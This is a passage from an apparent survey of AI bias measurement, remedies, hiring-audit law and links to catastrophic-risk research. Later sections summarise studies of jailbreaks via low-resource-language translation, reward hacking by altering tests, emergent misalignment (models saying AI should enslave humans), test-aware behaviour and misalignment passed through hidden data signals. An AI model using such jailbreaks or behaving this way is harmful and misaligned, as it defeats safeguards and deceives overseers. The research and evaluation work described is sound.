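Some benchmarks also contain basic errors. Truong and colleagues cite a review that found typos, missing words and comparisons between mismatched groups.

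### What valid measurement would need

A bias benchmark can be reliable but not valid, meaning that it gives the same score every time without measuring unfairness. Truong and colleagues set out four steps for avoiding this: decide what concern the measurement is about, define it precisely, choose a procedure for scoring it, and apply that procedure to data. They argue that researchers often skip the definition.

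They propose defining unfairness through three things: the benefit or harm b that a person receives, the characteristics s that shouldn't affect it, and the factors d that may justify different treatment. A system is fair if

F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d)

where F is the distribution of benefits and s and s′ are any two groups. In other words, people with the same d should have the same prospects whichever group they belong to. In hiring, d might be skills and experience, and in medicine it might be clinical need. Equal error rates fit the pattern too, with d as whether a person really is a case.

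The formula doesn't specify what belongs in d. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) found that recent models showed less bias related to explicitly stated gender and race but still had a significant bias related to educational background. An employer may consider a degree from a famous university a legitimate qualification, while a critic may think it mostly reflects family income. Researchers have to decide whether to include educational background in d, and explain their decision, before anyone can interpret the result.

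A valid audit of a hiring system would use the employer's own model, instructions and job advertisements, and measure each decision the system makes, from ranking to pay. It would vary names, wording and other clues separately, repeat each request, and reverse the order of candidates. It would also record the recruiter's final decision, because a recruiter may correct the model's bias or repeat it. *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025) tested this with simulated hiring systems. The 528 participants showed little racial bias when they chose candidates alone, but followed the system's bias when it gave them recommendations.

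### Bias in safety tools

Tools meant to prevent harm can also treat groups unequally. For software that detects AI-written text, the false positive rate matters most, because a false positive can lead to an unfair accusation of cheating. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. On average, the detectors labelled 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated, and all seven mislabelled the same 18. But the same detectors were almost always right about essays by American schoolchildren.

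Many detectors look for predictable wording, and people writing in a second language tend to use a smaller vocabulary and simpler sentences. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the essays by non-native writers, the false positive rate fell to 11.6%. A student who used AI to polish an essay was therefore less likely to be accused than one who wrote without it.

AI-text detectors can avoid bias against non-native English speakers. In 2024 Yang Jiang and colleagues built detectors of AI-generated essays for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate school, and found nearly perfect accuracy and no such bias. But they trained their detectors on essays from the same test, an advantage that a teacher using a general-purpose detector doesn't have. A more useful figure for a school is the detector's false positive rate among students like its own.

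Filters for abusive language flag African American English too often. They can also misclassify a mention of a group as an attack on it, which can silence the people they are supposed to protect. In 2018 Lucas Dixon and colleagues at Google tested a toxicity classifier with sentences that differed only in the identity they mentioned. It gave unreasonably high scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man", because words like "gay" appeared disproportionately often in the abusive comments in its training data.

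Refusals can also protect some users too little. In 2023 Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues translated 520 harmful requests from English into other languages with Google Translate and sent them to GPT-4. Fewer than 1% of the requests succeeded in English, compared with 53% in Zulu. An attacker who tried each request in several less common languages succeeded with 79% of them. The cause is probably mismatched generalisation, in which a model has abilities in areas that its safety training doesn't cover.

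The same weakness affects users who aren't trying to trick the models. In 2023, Yue Deng and colleagues found that such users were about three times as likely to get harmful content from ChatGPT and GPT-4 in less common languages as in widely used ones. In 2025, a group of government AI safety institutes tested two open-weight models in ten languages and found that safeguards were usually only slightly weaker outside English. But most of the ten were major languages, and they included none of the less common languages that Yong and colleagues tested, so the results don't show whether the gap has closed for speakers of languages like Zulu.

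## How bias is reduced

Developers can reduce a bias by changing the training data, the training objective or the cut-off applied to a system's scores. With a language model, they can also change its instructions, its post-training or its internal activations. Most of these remedies work in the tests designed for them, and several reduce accuracy only slightly, but they are less reliable in real use. Lawmakers and plaintiffs have therefore tried to make employers and software companies check their systems.

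### Changing the training data

Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders proposed a simple form of reweighting, which makes some training examples count for more than others. Each example gets the weight

w = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

Suppose an employer's records cover 1,000 applicants, half of them women, and the employer hired 200 men and 100 women. If hiring had been unrelated to sex, 150 of the 300 people hired would have been women. Each hired woman therefore counts as 150/100 = 1.5 examples and each hired man as 150/200 = 0.75. Rejected applicants are weighted the same way. Men and women then have the same hiring rate in the weighted data, so a model trained on this data moves towards demographic parity (equal selection rates). It also becomes worse at predicting whom this employer would have hired, which matters only if the employer's past decisions were sound.

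Developers can also reduce bias by adding training examples. In 2018 Jieyu Zhao and colleagues studied software that works out whom a pronoun refers to, for example whether "she" is the physician or the secretary. One system scored about 76 out of 100 on sentences that fitted a gender stereotype and 49 on sentences that went against it. The researchers added a copy of the training text with the genders swapped and used word lists with less gender bias. The system then scored about 64 and 63. Its accuracy on stereotyped sentences fell because it had relied on the stereotype to guess. Its performance on a standard benchmark fell by little more than a point.

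### Adding a constraint to training

A developer can instead build a definition of fairness into the training objective. If L(θ) is the model's average error with parameters θ, and FPR is a group's false positive rate, training can

minimise L(θ) subject to |FPR_A(θ) − FPR_B(θ)| ≤ ε

where ε is the largest gap the developer will accept. Many methods add a penalty for the gap to L(θ) instead, and a larger penalty gives up more accuracy for a smaller gap.

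In 2017 Muhammad Bilal Zafar and colleagues trained models to predict rearrest using ProPublica's data about defendants in Broward County. Their unconstrained model was right 66.8% of the time. It wrongly flagged 35% of Black defendants who were not rearrested and 17% of white ones, and it missed 31% of Black defendants who were rearrested and 61% of white ones. When they constrained the model to make both kinds of mistake at similar rates for the two groups, the gaps shrank from 18 and 30 percentage points to about 3 and 11, and accuracy fell by less than one point. Accuracy probably fell so little because many different models predict rearrest about equally well.

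If a system has equal error rates for two groups with different rearrest rates, its flags will be right more often for one group than for the other. Suppose it flags 60% of the people who are rearrested and 25% of those who aren't, among both Black and white defendants. In ProPublica's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were rearrested. At those rates, a flag would be right about 71% of the time for Black defendants and 61% for white defendants. A judge who read the flag the same way for everyone would overestimate the risk from white defendants.

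### Setting separate thresholds

The easiest remedy is to change the score a person needs for approval without changing the model. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro tested this in 2016 on about 300,000 American credit scores, assuming that a loan was worth making only if the borrower had at least an 82% chance of repaying. They compared different rules for setting the required score with the most profitable rule, which set a separate required score for each racial group.

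| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal approval rates among people who would repay | 92.8% |
| Equal approval rates among people who would repay, and among those who would not | 80.2% |
| Equal approval rates overall (demographic parity) | 69.8% |

The cost depends heavily on the lender's definition of fairness. Under all three fairness rules, two people with the same score can also get different answers because of their race. The rules are easy to apply, but American law generally prohibits such differences in lending, and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

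### Telling a language model not to discriminate

Employers who use a chatbot to screen applicants usually can't retrain it, but they can add an instruction not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks tried four such instructions, from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fairness principles, in realistic résumé tests that had revealed bias simpler tests missed. Despite the instructions, adding Meta's description of its culture and other company details widened the gap in Mistral Small 24B's interview rates from about 2 percentage points to 11, in favour of Black candidates.

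Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, developed gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same setting. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the answer removed these gaps, but they came back when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps were about as large after the researchers deleted phrases about welcoming people from all backgrounds from Meta's description, so those phrases don't seem to explain the result. An employer can't assume that wording that worked in one prompt will work in another.

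Telling a model not to discriminate can also overcorrect its bias. In 2023, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic asked a large model about admitting law students who differed only in race. The model favoured white students by 3 percentage points, but when told not to discriminate and to reason first, it favoured Black students by 7 points.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models on 60 Japanese-format résumés with 12 pairs of male and female names, using 43,200 requests in all. Every model favoured women, and instructing the models to be gender-neutral did not meaningfully reduce the bias. The study also tried removing applicants' names with a privacy filter, but GPT-4o then refused 42% of the requests, apparently because the filter's output triggered the model's own safety filter. Removing names would also have been an incomplete solution, since models can infer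 race from details such as membership of a college alumni group.

### Post-training

Developers can train a model further on examples or ratings that discourage unequal answers. The effect seems to be large, but outsiders can rarely isolate it. In the résumé audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured White-sounding names, GPT-4o-mini (2024) favoured Black-sounding names by 0.6 percentage points, and GPT-5.4-mini (2026) showed no clear gap. The researchers suggest that post-training first overcorrected the bias and then became more precise.

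That explanation fits the OpenAI models, but these also differ in size and training data. Meta's results show a less clear pattern. Of two Llama models released four months apart in 2024, the smaller had a gap of 3.0 points and the larger had almost none. The test also can't show how the change affected accuracy, because neither of two identical applicants is the right choice.

### Editing internal representations

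The internal method that Karvonen and Marks tested resembles the experiments that switch off a model's refusals. They averaged a model's activations over texts about people of each race, found the direction that separated the averages, and did the same for gender. During use, they reset every activation v to a neutral position along that direction:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) × u

Here u is the direction, with length 1, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If b is 2 and an activation measures 5 along u, the edit changes the 5 to 2 and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged.

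The edit reduced gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points in every realistic test, and usually to below 1. It also worked when an alumni group was the only clue to race, although the researchers had taken the directions from a separate set of invented texts. Accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. A simpler edit, which set the value along the direction to zero, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

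This is the strongest evidence for any of the language-model remedies, but the tests covered only Black and White candidates and men and women, mostly without detailed job descriptions. An employer also needs access to the model's activations, which companies don't normally give to users of commercial chatbots. An edit can also pass the test that defined the bias and still leave other traces that a model could use. Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed this in 2019 with older language software, which represents words as lists of numbers. After other researchers had removed a gender direction from the lists, a simple classifier could still tell with 89% accuracy which words had been associated with men and which with women.

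Instructions and internal edits are both meant to make a model treat two otherwise identical people alike. Neither guarantees equal selection or error rates across groups, because real groups of applicants differ in more than their names.

### New York City's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers who use automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent audit for bias every year, publish the results and notify applicants. For each racial group and sex, the auditor calculates an impact ratio:

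impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. Federal guidelines from 1978 treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but New York set no minimum. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that the law doesn't require employers to act on a disparity, and that employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules don't specify whether to audit the tool alone or the whole hiring process around it. The rules also don't require any figures on age, although age bias was larger than race or gender bias in some tests of language models.

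Few employers have published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Under 5% had published an audit report, but the rest weren't necessarily violating the law, because outsiders can't tell which of them used a tool that it covers. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 44 public reports, covering 116 audits, by November 2024.

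The city did little to enforce the law in its first two years. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* reports that the city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies. The agency had received only two complaints in two years, but this is weak evidence of compliance, since an applicant who never sees a notice has no reason to complain.

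DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the agency accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. The agency also has a new commissioner, more money and more staff. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies in November to expect more aggressive enforcement across the agency's work.

### Mobley v. Workday

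Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He says that Workday's screening tools kept him out of more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*). The case relies on disparate impact, a doctrine under which a practice can be illegal without intent to discriminate. If a neutral-looking test disproportionately screens out a protected group, the employer must show that the test is related to the job and necessary. Even then, the plaintiff can win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would have served the employer as well.

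The federal court's early rulings extended the doctrine's possible reach. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers who used its software. In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. In June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss further claims, including ones under disability law and California employment law, according to *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software* (Sunil, 2026). None of these rulings decided whether the software discriminates.

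The case could still matter more than New York's audits. A plaintiff whose claim survives can demand internal records that public audits don't contain, and damages would give a vendor a reason to fix a disparity rather than only report it.

### Delay in Europe and retreat in Colorado

The EU's AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk. Providers will have to manage the software's risks, examine its training data for bias and design it so that people can oversee it. EU lawmakers postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards.

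Mills (2026) writes in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the duties themselves have not changed. This also disappointed critics who consider the duties too heavy. Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*.

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before it took effect. The law would have required companies to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination. A federal court temporarily blocked it in April 2026, and in May the state enacted a replacement that deals mainly with notice, according to Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*.

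Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires companies, from 1 January 2027, to tell people when software will materially influence an important decision about them, such as one on a job, loan or home. If the decision goes against them, the company has 30 days to explain the software's role. The person can then correct false data and ask for a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The right of correction doesn't cover scores or predictions, so an applicant could fix a wrong employment date but not a biased ranking. The reviewer must not simply default to the software's output. This rule is sensible, because people in experiments readily follow biased recommendations, but compliance is hard to check.

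Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, usually after giving a company 60 days to fix a violation, and the act funds less than half of one extra post. People can still sue under the state's older discrimination laws, and the act makes clear that both the software's developer and the company using it can be liable. It also voids contracts that shift one party's liability for discrimination to the other. These liability provisions may reduce bias more than the notices will.

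Businesses and consumer groups disagree over the detailed rules. The attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise isn't binding and asks for at least 12 months to comply. EPIC, a privacy group, wants stronger rules. California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that they apply only where software substantially replaces human judgement, and that employers don't have to offer an opt-out or appeal if a hiring tool only assesses ability and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

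### The federal government changes sides

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact as far as the law allowed. He argued in the order that the doctrine pressures employers to consider race to avoid lawsuits. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles job discrimination complaints, then moved to close its pending disparate-impact cases by the end of September. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its rules against unintentional discrimination by organisations that receive its funding.

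An executive order can't repeal a statute, however, and Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991. Private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still sue under it, but they have to pay for their own investigations, which are difficult when the evidence is inside a vendor's software.

A second order, issued in July 2025 against what it called "woke AI", required agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It cited Gemini's racially altered historical figures as an example of what to avoid. The order covers only government purchases, but a developer that sells the same model to other customers may change it for them too. Making a model ignore names, as Karvonen and Marks did, is compatible with both the order and discrimination law, but tuning a model to select racial groups at equal rates could conflict with both. In December 2025, another order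 criticised Colorado's original act, saying it might force models to give false results to avoid unequal effects on groups.

### Equal treatment or equal outcomes

The political dispute reflects an older disagreement about what a fair system must do. Some people think it must treat individuals alike whatever their group, while others think it must also correct unequal outcomes between groups.

One argument for equal treatment is that balancing outcomes between groups can be unfair to individuals. An applicant rejected to balance the figures has usually done nothing to cause the imbalance, and the applicant who benefits may not have been harmed by it. Race and sex are also rough indicators of disadvantage, so a group adjustment can help a wealthy member of one group at the expense of a poor member of another. Gao and colleagues take this view, concluding that favouring either race fails a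 basic requirement of fairness. Equal treatment is also fairly easy to test, by changing the applicant's name and checking whether the decision changes.

Correcting outcomes can also harm third parties. In 2017 Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues used the Broward County data to compare rules for detaining 30% of defendants before trial. They estimated that, compared with using one risk threshold for everyone, equalizing false positive rates across groups would have raised violent crime by 7%, and equalizing detention rates would have raised it by 9%. These estimates depend on arrest records, which may exaggerate differences between groups.

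One argument for correcting outcomes is that treating equal scores equally is fair only if the scores mean the same thing for everyone. The health algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied ignored race but still underrated Black patients' needs, because it predicted costs rather than needs. In cases like this, a rule that ignores group membership passes on earlier unfairness, and software can apply that rule to millions of people. An outcome test may also be the only practical way to find the problem, since software has no intentions for a court to examine and its developers may not have known about it.

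American law contains both principles, and they can conflict. New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black ones, and the city feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled that discarding the results was itself racial discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a suit.

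How to reduce bias depends largely on whether a measured difference between groups is a legitimate reason for different decisions. Where the measurement is wrong, people who want equal treatment and people who want to narrow gaps between groups have reason to support the same remedy. For example, replacing predicted cost with a better measure of health treats equally sick patients alike and narrows the gap between groups. Both sides can also object to newer language models' preferences for Black-sounding and female names. These preferences violate equal treatment. They are also a poor way to correct past injustice, because nobody chose their size and they can appear or disappear when an employer adds a paragraph about company culture.

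The disagreement remains when an accurate measurement records a difference caused by unequal schooling, wealth or health. A supporter of equal treatment would address those causes directly and leave the hiring decision alone. A supporter of correction would reply that people need jobs and loans now, and that withholding them helps to pass the disadvantage on to their children. Improving the models can't settle this, because the dispute is about who should bear the burden of an injustice that the employer or lender may not have caused.

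## What this work gives to research on catastrophic risk

Research on near-term harms helps research on catastrophic risk most directly through safeguards, because the defences that stop a model from helping a criminal with malicious software also stop it from helping someone with a biological weapon. The two fields also share methods, and some of the failures they study have similar causes. But a model that resists jailbreaks and treats groups fairly could still behave dangerously even when no one is attacking it.

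### Jailbreak tests in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required one for each offshore oil and gas platform since the early 1990s, after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. AI developers are moving towards similar practices. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that in 2025 published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models.

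The simplest safety case is that a model doesn't know enough to help with a weapon. Once tests no longer support that claim, a developer has to argue that its safeguards will keep the knowledge from people who would misuse it, and jailbreak tests are the main evidence. A simplified version of the argument estimates the number of extra attacks as

A × b × u × k

Here A is the number of people who try to get help, b is the chance that each of them gets past the safeguards, u is how much the model's full help would raise that person's chance of success, and k is the share of that help the model can still give once jailbroken. If jailbreaks made a model's answers too poor to be useful, k would be small.

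Zhu and colleagues advise against counting on this. The strongest model they tested lost little accuracy when jailbroken, and it still did better on every benchmark than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. Attack text that evaded the classifiers better didn't make the answers worse. Developers should therefore set k at 1 in a safety case unless they have measured it for the particular model, jailbreak and task. The evidence is indirect, since the researchers used harmless biology questions, and most of their jailbreaks don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers.

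Estimating b is harder. Timm and colleagues distinguish a full safety case, which needs a detailed account of who might attack and how, from a minimum standard, which only tests whether a model withstands well-known attacks. A model that fails the minimum standard lacks defences that other companies already use, but a model that passes may still be unsafe. Timm and colleagues also reason that companies have worked hardest on preventing misuse for biological weapons and hacking, so a model that is weak there is probably weak elsewhere. A model that is strong in one of these areas may still be weak in others, since they found no universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in biology but found them in the other four domains.

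Some researchers compare a system with layered safeguards to an aircraft that can land after losing an engine, but safeguards under attack are more likely than engines to fail together.

### Methods with older origins

Most of the methods that the two kinds of research share began outside AI.

| Method | Earlier use | Use on near-term harms | Use on catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Military exercises, computer security | Getting chatbots to produce abuse | Getting chatbots to help with weapons |
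| Audits that change one detail | Studies of discrimination in housing and jobs | Changing the name on a résumé | Changing whether a scenario looks like a test |
| Checks of validity | Psychological and educational testing | Bias benchmarks | Safety benchmarks for AI agents |
| Incident reporting | Aviation | Databases of reported harms | Records of near misses |

Researchers studying near-term harms were the first to adapt some of these methods to AI. In 2022 Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic collected almost 39,000 attempts to get harmful replies from chatbots, ranging from offensive language to subtler unethical content. Developers now test whether models will help with weapons in much the same way. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes how researchers worried about social harms wanted models whose decisions people could understand, and how others now examine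 the internal workings of networks with catastrophic risk in mind. Researchers have also applied methods from work on catastrophic risk to near-term harms, for example by reducing bias in hiring tests with edits like those used on refusals.

Checks of validity have already exposed a weakness in one safety benchmark. R-Judge asks models to label records of AI agents' actions as safe or unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records caught):

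F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program that labels every record unsafe has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to π, the share of records that are unsafe, so its F1 score is 2π / (1 + π). In R-Judge, π is 0.527, which gives an F1 score of 0.69. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found that five of 21 models scored lower than this, although all five had some ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones.

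Incident reporting transfers less well to catastrophic risk. American pilots have been able to report near misses confidentially to NASA since 1976, and because airlines count their flights, analysts can compare the number of problems with the number of flights. AI incident databases have no comparable count of how often AI systems are used. To study a catastrophe that has never happened, researchers would have to learn from near misses, such as dangerous advice that nobody acted on, but the databases rely on press reports, which seldom cover them.

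### Proxies in biased and reward-hacking systems

Developers can rarely train a system directly on what they want, so they use a proxy. *Desired behaviors* links problems of alignment (getting AI to act as people intend) to the gap between what a model learns to do, such as predicting the next token on a web page, and what people want from it. *The sociolinguistic foundations of language modeling* treats social bias as one form of the same problem. The hospital algorithm that predicted patients' costs instead of their needs is one example. Another is reward hacking, as when a coding model earns its reward by altering the tests its program is supposed to pass.

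The similarity weakens as systems improve. A more accurate version of the hospital algorithm would have reproduced the same gap between cost and need, whereas a more capable model that searches for high rewards may find loopholes a weaker one would have missed. The remedies also differ. A better target removed most of the hospital algorithm's bias, and the algorithm didn't then search for flaws in the new target. A model trained with reinforcement learning can find and exploit such flaws, so research on bias is useful for warning about poorly chosen targets but helps less with systems that learn to exploit them.

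### Emergent misalignment

Training a model to behave badly in one narrow task can change its behaviour in many others, an effect that Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) call emergent misalignment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. Some of its answers to questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, said that AI should enslave humans or praised Nazi ideology. A judge model rated about 20% of its answers to eight such questions as misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

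They also trained comparison models on secure code, on complying with harmful requests, and on the same insecure code in cases where the user had asked for it, such as for a lesson. None became broadly misaligned in the same way. The researchers suggest that the apparent intent behind the examples matters. An assistant seems malicious when it hides flaws in a user's code, but not when it supplies them for a lesson.

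Later experiments produced the same effect with more everyday material. Edward Turner and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports, and got misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. Mia Taylor and colleagues trained models to exploit flaws in how harmless tasks were scored, and this also led to other misaligned behaviour. That result is the strongest link between ordinary faults in training and the failures that catastrophic risk researchers worry about.

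However, most of these experiments used at least some model-generated examples. In one study that mixed good and bad examples, broad misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure, so a few bad examples in a sound dataset may do little damage. Betley and colleagues also caution that their questions may not predict practical harm. The misaligned answers were scattered across subjects and didn't serve any consistent goal, whereas many scenarios for losing control of AI involve a model that persistently pursues a single goal.

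Several teams have found directions in models' activations that raise or lower this misalignment, similar to the direction that controls refusal. Narrow training may therefore strengthen something general that the model already represents. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the effect varied from question to question, and that a model's activations before the narrow training could help predict how misaligned its later answers would be. They also tried different training schedules but found no strong case of a model learning the narrow task equally well with less broad misalignment.

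### Misuse and misalignment

A test for jailbreaks can miss misalignment, and vice versa, because a jailbreak requires a person who wants something harmful, while a misaligned model can do harm when nobody has asked for it. The models that Betley and colleagues trained to write insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a developer who tested only refusals might have judged them safe. The models trained to comply with such requests were much less likely to give misaligned answers to ordinary questions, so a test using only those questions could have missed their willingness to help with harm.

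Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary models. Scores on AgentHarm, a benchmark that tests whether AI agents carry out harmful tasks on request, correlated fairly well with scores on a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks (0.72 across 19 models, after adjusting for general knowledge), but had little relation to whether the models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios (0.13). With so few models, the difference between the two correlations is uncertain. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, which may help explain why the small Llama 3.1 8B had the best score among the 18 models in the main comparison.

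Some safeguards work against both misuse and misalignment. An output filter can block instructions for a weapon whether a user asked for them or a misaligned model produced them unprompted. But banning accounts and checking customers' identities do nothing about a misaligned model. Such a model might also behave well only when it recognises a test, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often.

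Removing the visible signs of bad behaviour may leave its cause in place. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a GPT-4.1 model trained on insecure code generated sequences of numbers. The researchers discarded any answer that contained one of 34 numbers with negative associations, such as 666, but training another model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned. Changing a model's activations is also only a partial repair. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a Llama model that gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time after training on risky financial advice. Two methods of pushing its activations towards honesty cut the rate to 24.2% and 20.8%.

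### Safety benchmarks that track capability

If more capable models automatically do better on a safety benchmark, a company can present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how often this is possible. They collected 26 chat models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and used the weighted combination that varied most across the models as each model's capability score. It accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test scores. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark, counting a higher benchmark score as safer.

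| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Giving answers people prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Bias when the text gives the answer (BBQ) | 0.77 |
| Bias in decisions about people (Discrim-Eval) | 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Bias when the text doesn't give the answer (BBQ) | −0.37 |
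| Not simply agreeing with the user | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. Scores on most tests of bias and jailbreaks did not, so near-term research had produced some of the measures least open to this kind of misuse. The negative figures at the bottom mean that stronger models agreed with users more and had more dangerous knowledge. Ren and colleagues recommend that safety researchers concentrate on problems that won't be solved just by making models larger.

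A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful, though, because a more capable model may cause fewer accidents by understanding its instructions, which makes it safer. Ren and colleagues also go further than their evidence when they call alignment theory counterproductive, since a poor benchmark for a problem doesn't show that the problem is unimportant.

Correlations of this kind also depend on which models researchers choose. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in a set of 21 models (correlation −0.44). The correlation was much weaker in a larger set of 40 (−0.16), though chance could explain the difference. Models of similar capability from different companies often differed in safety, so capability alone is a poor guide to how safe a model is. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks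 for AI Agents* (2026), a review of 40 benchmarks, mentions early evidence that more capable agents can be easier to attack or more prone to misbehave.

The idea behind *Safetywashing*, by Ren and colleagues, has also spread beyond safety research. *Frontier Lag* (2026) compares its method to theirs, but examines academic claims about what AI can do.

### Harms that accumulate

Kasirzadeh argues that near-term harms could lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. In this accumulative account, many smaller harms weaken institutions until a shock they could once have survived causes a collapse. Writers on the subject usually imagine a decisive event instead, such as a superintelligent system seizing control.

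The paper illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Deepfakes have made public debate nearly impossible, poorly secured household devices give attackers a way in, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A cyberattack then cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, people no longer trust official information, riots spread, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

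A toy model shows what the argument needs. Let R be a society's resilience, d the damage done each year and g the recovery:

R next year = R this year − d + g

Suppose a society's resilience starts at 100, and each year it loses 5 points and regains 3. After twenty years its resilience will be 60, and a shock of size 70, which it would have survived at the start, would now destroy it. If it regained 5 points a year, its resilience would never fall. The account therefore depends on damage exceeding recovery for a long time.

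Kasirzadeh answers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 showed. But most economies and supply chains recovered, so the pandemic is also evidence of resilience. Another objection is that the account is too complex to yield predictions. Kasirzadeh regards the complexity as realistic and proposes monitoring many sectors for early warnings, as financial regulators do for systemic risk. However, until researchers can say what level of damage is dangerous, almost any run of bad news could seem to confirm the account.

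Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kasirzadeh includes only feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out organised resistance. This is slightly unfair, because Kasirzadeh's paper allows for temporary recoveries and mentions that people resist surveillance, although in the paper this resistance leads to more surveillance. The main point is still strong, and responses such as the temporary bans on Grok belong in g. Jedlička still warns that fear of advanced AI could itself cause serious social conflict before the technology arrives.

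*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a related danger that can develop without a final, sudden disaster. As AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government, institutions depend on people less and gradually stop serving their interests. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) uses the history of social media to explain why people might overlook such a process. Harm that builds up through daily use may never produce a single event that clearly breaks a rule, and it is harder to picture than a sudden disaster.

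None of these works measures whether AI is making institutions less able to recover. Researchers could look at public trust, but there is still too little evidence on how deepfakes affect it. To test the accumulative account, they would need to track both damage and recovery for years, for example by recording how long people take to correct their beliefs after a convincing fake and whether it takes longer each time.

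## Do present harms and catastrophic risks compete for attention?

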